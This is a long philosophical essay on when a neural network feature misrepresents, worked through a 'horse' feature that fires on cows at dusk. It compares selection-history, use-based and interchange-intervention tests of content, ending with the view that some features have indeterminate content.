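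A dusk cow with the correct label, "cow", has g = −1, so it subtracts 0.1 from the outline weight and leaves the mane weight unchanged. After one horse and one dusk cow, only the mane weight has grown, and the activation on dusk cows has returned to its starting value. In a batch of four horses and one dusk cow, the outline weight grows by 0.3 and the mane weight by 0.4, so the activation on dusk cows rises by 0.3 even though the dusk cow itself lowered it. As the network improves on horses, their g shrinks and the cows' share of the weight updates grows, so longer training would usually reduce the false firing. Some of it may remain if training stops early or manes are hard to see.

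A list of the images that activate a feature therefore doesn't show which of them the feature was selected for. A researcher could get closer by setting the feature's activation to zero on each training image in turn and measuring the change in loss. If the loss rises, the feature's activation on that image was reducing it. Ideally, she would repeat this on copies of the network saved during training, because a feature may form for one reason and persist for another, as flippers did.

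### The horse feature under different training sets

Suppose two image classifiers are trained on different pictures, and each learns a direction that, like the one in the invented example, fires on 95% of clear horses and 60% of cows at dusk. Each training set has 1,000 clear horses, so the direction fires on 950 of them. Setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.5 on each of those 950 pictures, so its firing on clear horses lowers the total loss by 475.

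The daylight set contains no dusk cows, and the dusk set contains 250, all correctly labelled "cow". The direction fires on 150 of these, and each firing adds 0.7 to the loss, for a total of 105. The table also includes a version of the dusk set in which the annotators mistook every dusk cow for a horse, so each of the 150 firings lowers the loss by 0.5.

| Training set | Loss saved on horses | Loss saved on dusk cows | Firing on a new dusk cow |
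|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 475 | no cases | undecided |
| Dusk, correct labels | 475 | −105 | error |
| Dusk, cows labelled "horse" | 475 | 75 | correct |

With the correctly labelled dusk set, firing on these images saved a net 370 units, which helps explain why training kept the direction. All of the saving came from horses. Firing on dusk cows reduced it, so training can't have selected the direction for those firings, and the 30 firings on dusk cows in the test set are errors. Under fit measures, the same activations count as correct. The harm from firing on dusk cows is also evidence against "horse-like outline" as the content, because dusk cows have that outline too.

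The daylight set doesn't settle the content in this way. One could say that the content is still "horse", because horses produced all of the saving and dusk cows produced none. That seems to rule out "horse or dusk cow". Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses the parallel worry that a predator's cells might represent "mosquito or pellet" when there were no pellets where the species evolved. He notes that one could as well say "mosquito or flying pig", and that ruling out such contrived properties is a problem for philosophy in general. But "horse-like outline" isn't contrived. If all 950 horses had that outline, it explains the saving about as well as "horse" does, and if it is the content, the direction applies correctly to a dusk cow.

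One reader of the dialogue raised a version of this objection. Suppose none of your ancestors ever saw a cow at night, so selection never acted against responding to one. Your response to a cow at night then has the same origin as your response to any particular horse, since both are side effects of responses that were useful with other animals. This seems right for the daylight set, but it fails if the training data included dusk cows and firing on them raised the loss. Someone who has the data can check which case applies.

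She would also have to check the labels. If the annotators systematically mistook dusk cows for horses, firing on a dusk cow lowered the loss, so by the same reasoning the firing is correct. One mislabelled cow wouldn't have this effect, because Shea requires stabilisation to be systematic, so an accidental benefit doesn't create a function.

### Selection in the future

The same reader suggested looking instead at what happens to the response afterwards. If you mistake the cow for a horse, a friend points out the horns, and you never make the mistake again, then your response was a malfunction because it was about to be selected against. If responding to cows at night goes on being useful, you have a detector for horses and cows at night. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) develops a theory of this general kind, in which an agent's capacities to evaluate and reshape its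 own representations make misrepresentation possible.

Shea prefers a backward-looking account of functions for two reasons. Almost any output would be stabilised under some circumstances, so a forward-looking account yields far too many functions. And an effect that hasn't happened yet can't explain why the system behaves as it does now.

Appealing to future selection raises a further problem for networks. Many are never trained again after release, so they have no future selection. Others are copied, and the copies can be trained differently. If one customer trains a downloaded classifier further on correctly labelled images of cows at dusk, and another trains a copy to find hoofed animals, today's firing on a cow is a malfunction by the first customer's training and a success by the second's, even though the two copies are identical at the time of firing.

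### Parts and wholes

Training lowers the loss of the whole network, so perhaps no single part has a function. Another reader of the dialogue made this point by saying that a network could recognise objects perfectly using parts that respond to a horse, a cow at night, a submarine or the back leg of a tarantula, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement.

Suppose one feature fires on horses and submarines, another on horses and cows at night, and a third on horses and tarantula legs, and the network outputs "horse" only when all three fire. A submarine activates only the first feature, so the output is correct and training doesn't correct the feature's response. The features lowered the loss by firing on horses. If that determines what they represent, each feature represents horses, and the first feature's response to a submarine is an error that doesn't raise the loss and that further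 training wouldn't remove. It seems odd to say that part of a network is malfunctioning when the network's outputs are all correct. The three features together may be a better candidate for representing horses than any one of them.

Selection on a whole doesn't always have this result. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, yet hearts have functions because we can describe what they contributed to survival. Gradient descent even computes a separate adjustment for every weight. But it makes sense to assign a function to a part only if its contribution can be distinguished from those of its neighbours, and whether it can may vary from one feature to the next. Shea assigns his functions to the outputs of whole systems. The contents of the parts then depend on how they help to produce those outputs, and therefore on the rest of the network.

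Later layers can also stop an error from affecting the loss. Suppose a later layer detects horns and cancels the effect of the horse direction on dusk cows. Zeroing the direction on those pictures then leaves the loss unchanged, and the −105 in the table becomes 0. Training no longer discourages the direction from firing on dusk cows, although the direction behaves exactly as before. If this firing raised the loss until the later layer learned to detect horns, only copies of the model saved earlier in training would show it.

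### The frog and the photographer's name

Even a complete selection history can fit several contents. The usual philosophical example is a frog whose visual system produces a certain signal when something small and dark moves nearby, which makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The signal could mean "fly", "frog food", or "small, dark, moving thing". If each successful snap caught a fly, all three contents were true every time. When a child rolls a small pellet past the frog, the signal is wrong if it means "fly" or "frog food", but correct if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

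Millikan's theory favours "frog food", because food is what the prey-catching mechanism needed to do its job. Other versions of teleosemantics give the signal other contents. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) regards intuition as a poor way to choose between them and suggests an empirical test.

Artiga separates two difficulties, using neurons in dragonflies that fire only in response to small targets moving in a particular direction. The first is the distality problem, whether the neurons represent the insect or a pattern of light. Millikan can deal with this, since catching a pattern of light never fed a dragonfly. The second is which of the insect's properties the neurons represent. The insect was a mosquito, nutritious, small and not poisonous, and all of these properties helped to explain why chasing it was successful. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory doesn't choose between them. He also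 rejects the suggestion that the neurons represent all of them at once, which gives a single answer but not one that any scientist would propose. Some philosophers accept that such cases have no single right answer.

In a classifier, a lower loss plays the role that food plays for the frog. Firing on the 950 horses lowered the loss because those pictures were labelled "horse", so the closest match for "frog food" is "picture labelled 'horse'". When the labels are accurate, "picture labelled 'horse'" and "horse" cover the same training pictures. When annotators mislabel dusk cows as horses, only the first covers those cows, and the label explains why firing on them lowers the loss.

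Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports the opposite intuition. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to see something red. The habit happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, and selection favours the mutation solely for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state doesn't represent red, because red itself didn't help the kimu survive. Pietroski finds this implausible.

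A classifier could be in the same position. Suppose all the training pictures of horses came from one photographer, who prints her name in the corner, and a feature fires on the name. Firing lowered the loss because the pictures showed horses and were labelled "horse". By Millikan's reasoning, the feature represents horses, or pictures with that label, so it makes an error when it fires on her photograph of a lorry. On Pietroski's view, the feature represents the name, so it is correct to fire on that photograph. Both sides agree about what happened in training, so looking at the training data again would not settle the dispute.

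### Copied weights and weights set by hand

The best-known objection to historical theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by accident assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The duplicate behaves like the original but has no history of selection or learning, so on a historical theory its states represent nothing.

The nearest case for networks is a file of weights that a random number generator happens to produce and that matches a trained network's weights digit for digit. Both networks fire on the same cow at dusk. On a historical theory, the firing is a mistake only in the trained network, and no experiment on the two networks could reveal the difference. An ordinary copy of a trained network is less of a problem for the theory, because training explains why the copy has its weights, much as an animal's ancestry explains why it has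 a heart. If an engineer sets the weights by hand, the features may have functions by design, but their content depends on what the engineer meant them to do.

Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled contents, but, as Landau and Keren explain, he thinks it would acquire them as it learned from feedback. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that the duplicate's brain would soon begin to optimise its thoughts to match the world. A network with frozen weights can't acquire contents this way. On this view, researchers can't determine a feature's content from the weights alone, so the many people who study networks with public weights but unpublished training data lack part of the evidence.

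### The world, the text or the next token

A language model's "horse" feature may apply to horses or only to words about them, as with the "dark horse" sentence. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to the next token, or piece of text. The feature could be correct when the situation described includes a horse, when the passage is about horses, or when words related to horses are likely to come next.

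In the sentence "There is no horse here, so the stable must be empty", a horse feature might fire at the word "horse" and still be active just before "stable". If the model gives "stable" a probability of 0.20 with the feature active and 0.02 without it, firing lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, from 3.91 to 1.61. Over many sentences like this, training would strengthen a feature for firing where there is no horse. The firing is an error only if the content is "a horse is present". If the content is that the passage concerns horses, or that words about horses are likely, the feature is doing what training selected it to do.

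Even a feature that is about horses themselves need not be mistaken when it fires on "There is no horse in the stable". Someone who thinks that there is no horse in the stable has to think about horses, and the thought may be true. The network can represent the word "no" elsewhere, and the error would lie in combining the two wrongly, for instance by answering that the stable has a horse in it. The feature would more clearly be in error if it fired on "He laid the plank across the horse", where the horse is a carpenter's trestle. If the firing makes "saddle" more likely when the next words concern a saw, it raises the loss. With enough such sentences in the training data, the training history would count against the firing, as it did with the correctly labelled dusk cows.

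According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a teleosemanticist who holds that a language model's features are about the world would need the model to have functions directed at particular things in the world, and representations of those things that help it fulfil those functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that both are possible. They don't regard the model's indirect contact with the world as an obstacle, because most people can think about enriched uranium from what others have told them, without ever having been near it.

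Coelho Mollo and Millière accept, however, that predicting the next token is too narrow a function to give features content about the world, so they look for a broader one in fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that this second network scores highly. Since the people ranking answers are often told to prefer truthful ones, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of stating facts, and that a false statement is a misrepresentation by the model's own standard.

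They also suggest that a prompt with a few worked examples can give a model such a function while the prompt lasts. For instance, a prompt that pairs colour names with numerical codes sets a task that the model can get wrong. They count this as learning because other researchers have found that it works like a form of gradient descent, but no weights change, so nothing persists afterwards.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the same theory but argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting its requirement of a suitable selection history. On its account, features in a pretrained model represent which words tend to appear together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's judgements of the model's answers. The paper doesn't conclude that models lack understanding,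 because it argues that a system can understand without having representations directed at the world. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the people who rate the model's answers.

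The difference between facts and beliefs matters when the raters are wrong. Suppose they judge 100 statements about horses, getting 95 right and wrongly believing the other 5, including "horses never lie down". Training rewards the model for agreeing with the raters on all 100 statements, but for stating the truth on only 95. If a feature fires on "horses never lie down" and leads the model to endorse it, the model is rewarded. The feature's firing is an error if its function is to mark true statements, but not if its function is to mark what people believe.

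Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters' beliefs only connect the model to the world, as light connects the frog to the fly. But a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, while a model that repeats the raters' mistake still gets its reward. This difference favours human belief as the content, for the same reason that the annotators' labels were a better candidate than the animals when annotators mistook cows at dusk for horses. The argument applies only where people's opinions decide the reward. If a model is rewarded for writing a program that runs correctly, agreeing with a mistaken rater doesn't increase its reward.

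## Content as what the rest of the network does with the feature

A researcher without access to the training data can still observe what later layers do when a feature fires. On the use-based view, these effects give the feature its content. The horse direction represents horses if later layers respond to its firing in ways that suit a picture of a horse. It misrepresents a cow at dusk if it fires for the cow and later layers respond in those same ways.

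Baker and colleagues place this idea at Level 3 of their scheme, which requires actual use. They suggest that when a person or a robot grasps at an object that isn't there, we can find the misrepresentation by looking for the internal state that affected later processing as if the object were there. This approach can handle features that are usually wrong, which fit measures struggle with. Even if nine in ten of the grasps a state led to were empty, the grasping would still be evidence that the state stands for an object within reach.

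Evidence of how the rest of a network uses a feature has to be causal. For the brain's face-selective area, Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation made people see something like a face, and others in which damage impaired face recognition but spared other visual abilities. Correlation alone could not have shown that the brain uses the area's activity to recognise faces.

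Suppose two image classifiers each have a direction that responds to the same image of a cow at dusk. A researcher sets that direction to zero in each classifier and compares the later layers before and after the change.

| Later result for the dusk cow | First network: on → zeroed | Second network: on → zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| "Mane" activation | 3.0 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| "Saddle" activation | 1.2 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
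| "Large four-legged animal" activation | 4.0 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 1.0 |
| Probability of the label "horse" | 0.70 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| Probability of the label "cow" | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.30 |

In the first network, the firing adds a mane and a saddle and makes "horse" the favoured label, which would be right for a horse but is wrong for a cow. In the second network, the firing adds only "large four-legged animal" and doubles the probabilities of both "horse" and "cow", so it favours neither. On the use-based view, the first network has misrepresented the cow as a horse, while the second has correctly applied a broad concept.

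The two directions could fire on exactly the same pictures at the same strengths, in which case every fit measure would score them equally. But under the broad reading of the second direction, its failure to fire on a daylight cow still counts as a miss, unless another feature responds to those cows and later layers don't use that failure as evidence that no animal is there.

### Harding's three criteria

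Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. She divides a network at the layer of interest. The earlier part turns an input into a vector of activations, and the later part turns that vector into an output. The vectors that the network produces across a task represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

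1. Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property Z from the vector h. The probe's expected loss on new examples can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. The mutual information between Z and h is therefore at least H(Z) minus that loss. If half the inputs have the property, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if the probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the property.

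The test for use removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the vector, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention has to make every plausible, successful probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switches to "was", its output may be worse, but this is no evidence that it had been using information about number.

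In the third test, the researcher corrects the vector by changing it so that the probes move towards the true answer, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in the expected way, the original vector misrepresented the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the vector towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

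For the dusk cow, the test would lower the activation of the horse direction. In the first network, this raises the probability of "cow" from 0.15 to 0.45, which supports the claim that the direction misrepresented the cow as a horse. In the second, it lowers the probability of the right label from 0.60 to 0.30, so the test gives no reason to think that the direction misrepresented the cow.

Harding takes the task and a measure of good performance as given, and uses that measure to judge whether an output has improved. This lets her avoid the question of how a network's states could have content independently of the people who interpret them. It also means that the test relies on the standards of whoever set the task, including any mistakes in the labels.

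### Yetman's objection

In Yetman (2025), *Representation in large language models*, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims that these conditions, which do not include misrepresentation, are jointly sufficient, but doesn't claim that they are necessary.

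Harding's reason for her third criterion is that misrepresentation helps to explain failure. Yetman replies with two maps of Toronto. Someone who has an accurate map but misaligns its compass rose will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well by keeping to them. Success therefore depends on how the system uses a representation as well as on how accurate it is. Yetman concludes that a list of conditions for being a representation doesn't need to mention misrepresentation, and adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

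The maps separate accuracy from success, but the second example works only because a map can be wrong about side streets, so it presupposes that misrepresentation is possible. Harding's criterion requires only that possibility, and she says that treating an input as something it isn't will typically, though not always, harm performance. The point about knowledge is even weaker, because a person who knows that it is sunny meets the criterion by having a belief that would have been false on a dull day.

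The highway map is a bigger problem for Harding's third test, which finds a misrepresentation only if correcting the vector improves the output. Correcting the side streets on the map wouldn't improve a trip along the highway, so the test would find no error in the map. Two errors can also cancel out. If a network's later layers mixed up horses and cows, the network might label a cow at dusk correctly only because an earlier feature had misrepresented it as a horse. Correcting the feature would then produce the wrong label.

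Dropping the criterion makes it harder to decide whether a particular firing is an error. The horse direction carries information about horses and about the broader class "horse or dusk cow". In the first network, later layers exploit its firing, which enables reliable responses to members of both classes and plays a causal part in those responses. The direction therefore seems to meet Yetman's four conditions for either content. Yetman was asking whether language models have representations at all, and leaves open what fixes their content. The conditions can support the claim that the direction represents something without settling whether it is wrong about the cow.

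### Swapping activations between pictures

The tests so far examine one property at a time, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a whole computation. The researcher specifies a high-level model with a few variables and a rule for calculating each one. The network implements this model if some mapping translates its internal states into values of the variables, and interventions on the network have the same effects under that mapping as the corresponding interventions on the model. The high-level model is called a causal abstraction of the network because it leaves out most of the detail but keeps the causal structure.

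For example, a researcher might study a classifier that decides whether a picture shows someone riding a horse. A possible high-level model of the classifier has two variables, H for whether there is a horse and R for whether someone is sitting astride something. The high-level model outputs "riding" when both are "yes" and "not riding" otherwise. Under the researcher's hypothesis, H aligns with the horse direction, and an activation above the threshold counts as "yes".

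Variables often align with directions when they don't align with neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether the objects match in both pairs. The expected algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could match them to directions by rotating the axes of a layer. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, likewise locates representations in patterns of activation spread across a layer, since the network performs its trained task by transforming those patterns.

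An interchange intervention tests the alignment by using two pictures:

1. Run the network on a source picture, say a horse alone in a field, and record the activation of the horse direction.
2. Run it on a base picture, say a woman on a bicycle, until it reaches the same layer.
3. Replace the direction's activation with the recorded value, leaving the other directions in that layer alone.
4. Let the later layers finish, and compare the output with the prediction of the high-level model.

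Without the swap, both pictures lead to "not riding". With it, the high-level model takes H from the field picture and R from the bicycle picture, so it predicts "riding". If the network also outputs "riding", the swap can't simply have copied the source picture's output. Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

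Yetman describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues intervened on a network trained on the board game Othello. They changed the network's internal record of a square from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, and its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is better evidence of the record's content than a drop in performance would be, because the output changed in the specific way we would expect if the record had that content.

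Some interventions are too strong to show much about how a network normally uses a feature. Yetman also describes work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original activation. Claude then identified itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but is poor evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength.

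Suppose the horse direction's activation, a, never exceeds 6 on real pictures, and a later neuron computes max(0, a − 15). The neuron then outputs 0 on every real picture. If a researcher multiplies an activation of 4.2 by ten, a becomes 42 and the neuron outputs 27. The researcher might then attribute to the direction an effect it never has on real pictures.

Interchange interventions avoid such extreme values because each value comes from a real input, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. The street scene now has a strong horse activation but none of the hooves or hair that usually go with it, and perhaps no real picture puts the network in that state. Choosing similar base and source pictures reduces the problem, and Harding suggests comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

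Researchers can also change the stimulus without directly altering the system's internal states. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs were reported to hunt cardboard cutouts just as they hunt worms. If the cutouts share only a worm's general shape and movement, the frogs presumably don't need anything else to detect prey. But an artificial stimulus can engage a different mechanism from the natural one, so this method has a weakness similar to that of altering internal states.

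### The eight failed swaps

Suppose the researcher makes 100 swaps in the riding classifier. Every base picture shows someone astride something other than a horse, so the predicted output depends only on the source.

| Source picture | Swaps | Output "riding" | Match the content "horse" | Match "horse or dusk cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | 60 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Dusk cow | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
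| Neither | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 92 | 94 |

On the hypothesis that the feature's content is "horse", 92 of the 100 swaps turn out as predicted. The other eight could be errors by the network or evidence that the hypothesis is wrong.

"Horse or dusk cow" does slightly better, with 94. If the four dusk cows that didn't produce "riding" all had visible horns, an exception for horns raises the total to 98. If the two failed horses were facing away from the camera, another exception raises it to 100. This is the disjunction problem again, with interventions in place of correlations. Geiger and colleagues discuss the general case, in which a network almost implements one algorithm and perfectly implements another that includes the exceptions. They conclude that intermediate states can misrepresent only if we have reason to prefer some abstractions to others that may be more accurate.

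The recorded activations help locate the failures. Suppose the direction passed its threshold on 58 of the horses, 6 of the dusk cows, and none of the other sources. Then the output was "riding" exactly when the direction was above threshold, so the later layers behaved consistently in all 100 swaps. The eight mismatches arose earlier, when the network turned the source pictures into activations. If the direction had instead been strongly active on the two failed horses, the later layers would also have been relying on something else, and the proposed alignment would be wrong.

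This consistency makes it reasonable to treat the eight cases alike, but it doesn't determine whether the direction means "horse". Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons for preferring the less accurate model. One is that the larger system tends to correct the response as an error, as on Buckner's forward-looking theory. A frozen classifier with no later check, however, has no such tendency. The other is that the simpler model may predict new cases better.

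Brightening the pictures won't separate the hypotheses. A cow in a bright picture is no longer a dusk cow, so both "horse" and "horse or dusk cow" predict that the direction will stop firing. Testing new sources of confusion is more useful. If the direction represents horses and misfires when details are hard to see, it should also fire on some cows in fog and some deer behind frosted glass. "Horse or dusk cow" gives no reason to expect either, so its defender would have to add another item after each result. If the horse hypothesis keeps predicting where the failures occur, researchers have good reason to call them errors. If the new failures follow no pattern, researchers should reconsider that hypothesis.

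Even a successful series of predictions would not rule out "horse-like outline" as the feature's content. We would also expect a feature with that content to fire on cows in fog, and the firing would be correct.

A high score also means little if the researcher can choose any mapping. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if the mapping is unrestricted and a few mild conditions hold, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. A single direction with one threshold allows far less freedom. But a researcher who tried thousands of directions and kept the one with the most successful swaps should test it again on pictures not used in the search, including kinds of pictures the search left out.

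### When the use is disjunctive too

When the first network adds a mane and a saddle to a dusk cow, it seems to be treating the cow as a horse, but this could equally be how it treats anything that is a horse or a dusk cow. The same problem arises for the later features. "Mane" also fires on dusk cows, so it may represent "mane or dusk cow's neck". We can look at what the network does with "mane" in turn, but eventually we reach the output. Geiger and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content. In a classifier, the output labels have the meanings that people gave them.

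A defender of the use-based view can ask when the feature's effects would be appropriate. A saddle suits a horse but not a cow, even if the network adds one to both. This is a good reason to prefer "horse" to the disjunction, but it requires a standard of success in addition to a description of causes and effects. Harding takes that standard from the task, while Wentworth and Petersen take it from what training optimised the feature for.

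A standard of success still doesn't determine which step went wrong. Baker and colleagues call it "misuse" when a state contains good information and the system uses it badly, and they apply the term to the person in prism glasses. Similarly, the direction might correctly represent a horse-like outline while later layers wrongly infer a mane from it, in which case the error would be in the later layers.

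Other uses of the direction may help to decide between "horse" and "horse-like outline". Suppose it also fires on bronze horses, and later layers combine it with a metallic texture to produce "statue" without adding a mane. That would favour "horse-like outline", since the network uses the shape even when no animal is present. If every use depends on there being a live horse, "horse" is the better description. But different uses may support different descriptions. Baker and colleagues accept that a state can acquire a new role and that several accounts of what it is for may be legitimate. Their example is a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and is now used for reading.

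### Mistakes as bad predictions

A reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue proposed that an activation in response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. This standard requires neither a task set by people nor a history of selection. Someone who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong, but someone who expects a brown coat or black-and-white patches with equal probability may have the concept "horse or cow at night". The reader wanted an account that also covered mistakes about things with no bearing on survival, such as taking a comet for a star.

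Two hypothetical networks predict the next frame of a video. In both, a direction fires on dim animals, half of them horses and half cows, just before a torch lights them up. The first network then gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 each time, and the second gives it 0.50. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right animal, the first network's loss is 0.05 on each horse and 3.00 on each cow, an average of 1.52, while the second network's loss is always 0.69. If a feature's content is what the rest of the network does with it, the firing on a cow is mistaken in the first network and correct in the second.

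This makes the disjunctive reading testable, because a network that represents "horse or cow at night" should make predictions that allow for both. The proposal is also easy to apply to a language model, whose predictions can be compared with the text that comes next, though a good prediction about text may not be a true belief about an animal.

The test needs some refinement. If 95% of the dim animals were horses, a probability of 0.95 would be the best available prediction, yet the network would still be wrong about the occasional cow. The test therefore has to apply to the particular case, and it needs a way to separate a claim from a hedge, since a probability of 0.70 could count as either. A mistaken activation can also lead to a correct prediction by luck. If the network predicts a brown horse and the torch reveals a brown cow, it predicted the coat correctly but still misrepresented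 the cow as a horse.

An activation that makes no difference to the output is a harder case. Suppose the riding classifier receives a picture of a cow alone in a field at dusk, and the horse direction fires. Nobody is riding anything, so the answer is "not riding" whether or not the direction fires. The activation leads to no bad prediction, so on the proposal it isn't a mistake. Harding's third test gives the same result, because correcting the vector wouldn't improve the output. Yet copying that activation into the picture of the woman on the bicycle would produce "riding". It would be strange if the network mistook the cow for a horse only when someone was riding it.

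A better version is based on what the activation would lead to if the network used it in its usual way. Harding's informal account of an incorrect representation includes such a condition, although her formal test doesn't. On this view, the firing in the empty field is an error because later layers normally treat that firing as a sign of a horse, and an interchange intervention that supplies a rider can expose the error. Yetman's faulty map is likewise wrong about the side streets even on days when the driver stays on the highway.

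The revised version does not apply if later layers never use the direction on any picture. A probe might still decode "horse" from that direction, but on the use-based view the direction's firing on a cow would be neither correct nor mistaken.

The revised version also gives no clear answer when later layers always compensate for a response. For example, they might detect horns and cancel the direction's effect on every horned cow. We could say that the direction misrepresents these cows as horses and a later layer corrects the error, or that it correctly represents a horse-like outline, which the network treats as a horse only when there are no horns. On either account, copying the activation into the network as it processes a picture without horns would lead it to identify a horse, so this swap can't decide between them.

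## Content that is vague or has no single answer

For a direction trained only on daylight pictures, "horse" and "horse-like outline" explain the training history about equally well, and swapping activations between pictures doesn't reliably distinguish them. Researchers can keep looking for a better test, or they can accept that some features have vague content or no single content, so some of their firings are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

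A mule may be a borderline case of "horse", but a cow at dusk is not, because it clearly isn't a horse and clearly has a horse-like outline. With the cow, the doubt is about whether the direction represents "horse" or "horse-like outline".

### Several contents at once

In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Karl Bergman (2021) defends realism about indeterminacy, the view that some representations have no unique content. He starts from the long dispute over what a frog's visual signal represents. Theorists disagree about how to derive the signal's content and about which content a successful theory should deliver. The content should make sense of what the frog does, which favours "fly", but it should also reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". Both demands are reasonable, and intuition can't settle how to weigh them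 because theorists' intuitions differ. Bergman concludes that the signal has several contents, and that each side has noticed a different one.

Disagreement alone is weak evidence that there is no single answer, since people disagree about many questions that have one. Bergman's better argument is that the rival theorists accept the same facts about the frog. They each pick a condition that did help the frog's ancestors feed, and they differ only over which condition to call "the content". Someone who declines to choose among these conditions can still explain everything the frog does.

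Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, makes the view more exact. A theory of content gives a condition for having each content, and a state's "indeterminacy profile" is the set of all contents whose conditions it meets. For the direction trained in daylight, the profile might contain "horse" and "horse-like outline". Bergman proposes to judge a theory that yields such profiles by the criteria that apply to any theory of content:

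- Theoretical adequacy: the contents do the work that people expect of them. They set a standard that a state can violate, they make sense of the behaviour it produces, and the state carries information about them.
- Extensional adequacy: the theory accounts for the contents that people actually attribute.

Bergman treats each content in the profile as a separate standard, so that there is still a standard a state can violate. A firing can then be correct by one standard and wrong by another.

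| Picture on which the direction fires | By the standard "horse" | By the standard "horse-like outline" |
|---|---|---|
| Standing horse | correct | correct |
| Cow at dusk | error | correct |
| Horse curled up asleep | correct | error |
| Lorry front | error | error |

The cow gets no single verdict, but the lorry is an error by both standards (assuming that lorry fronts don't have the outline).

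Bergman suggests scoring each candidate content on both behaviour and information, using an analysis by Martínez in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. Suppose the direction trained in daylight is now applied to the correctly labelled dusk set and fires on 950 horses (each firing reduces loss by 0.5 units) and 150 cows (each firing increases it by 0.7). "Horse" is true for 86% of the 1,100 firings and "horse-like outline" for all of them, so the direction is a better indicator of the outline. But a firing reduces loss by 0.50 on average when "horse" is true and by only 0.34 when "horse-like outline" is true. The network's response therefore makes more sense if there is a horse, so neither content scores higher on both measures.

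These scores also help with extensional adequacy. A researcher interested in what triggers the direction will tend to label it "horse-like outline", while one interested in why the network benefits from it will prefer "horse". However, the simplest version of the theory also allows contents that almost nobody accepts, such as an image on the frog's retina. Bergman leaves open whether to tolerate these or tighten the theory. The same question would arise for a network if the theory allowed a pattern of pixel values as content.

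Bergman expects a state's content to become less indeterminate as the state takes part in more inference and learning. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore dark specks after hearing the pop of an air gun, because pellets are unpleasant to swallow. If the frog's signal meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would now miss things it ought to register, even though it had become better at feeding. The change is more naturally described if the signal means "fly" or "food". Similarly, a network that learns not to activate its horse direction when it detects horns has improved if the direction means "horse", but has got worse if it means "horse-like outline". Bergman also notes the philosopher Peter Schulte's reply that the learning may have changed the content instead of revealing it.

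### How far the comparison with vagueness goes

In his 2021 paper, Bergman uses vagueness to show that indeterminacy can be harmless. He contrasts vagueness with a problem from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If meaning something by a word is just continuing to use it as before, then any future use is acceptable, because some rule always fits both the past uses and the new one. Words would then have no meaning. The use of vague words, however, has limits. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but it is wrong to apply it to a man with a full head of hair, or to an electron. The contents that theorists propose for the frog's signal also fall within limits, since nobody suggests that it represents distant helicopters. These contents can be ordered from what the frog detects to what benefits it, much as possible boundaries for "tall" are ordered by height.

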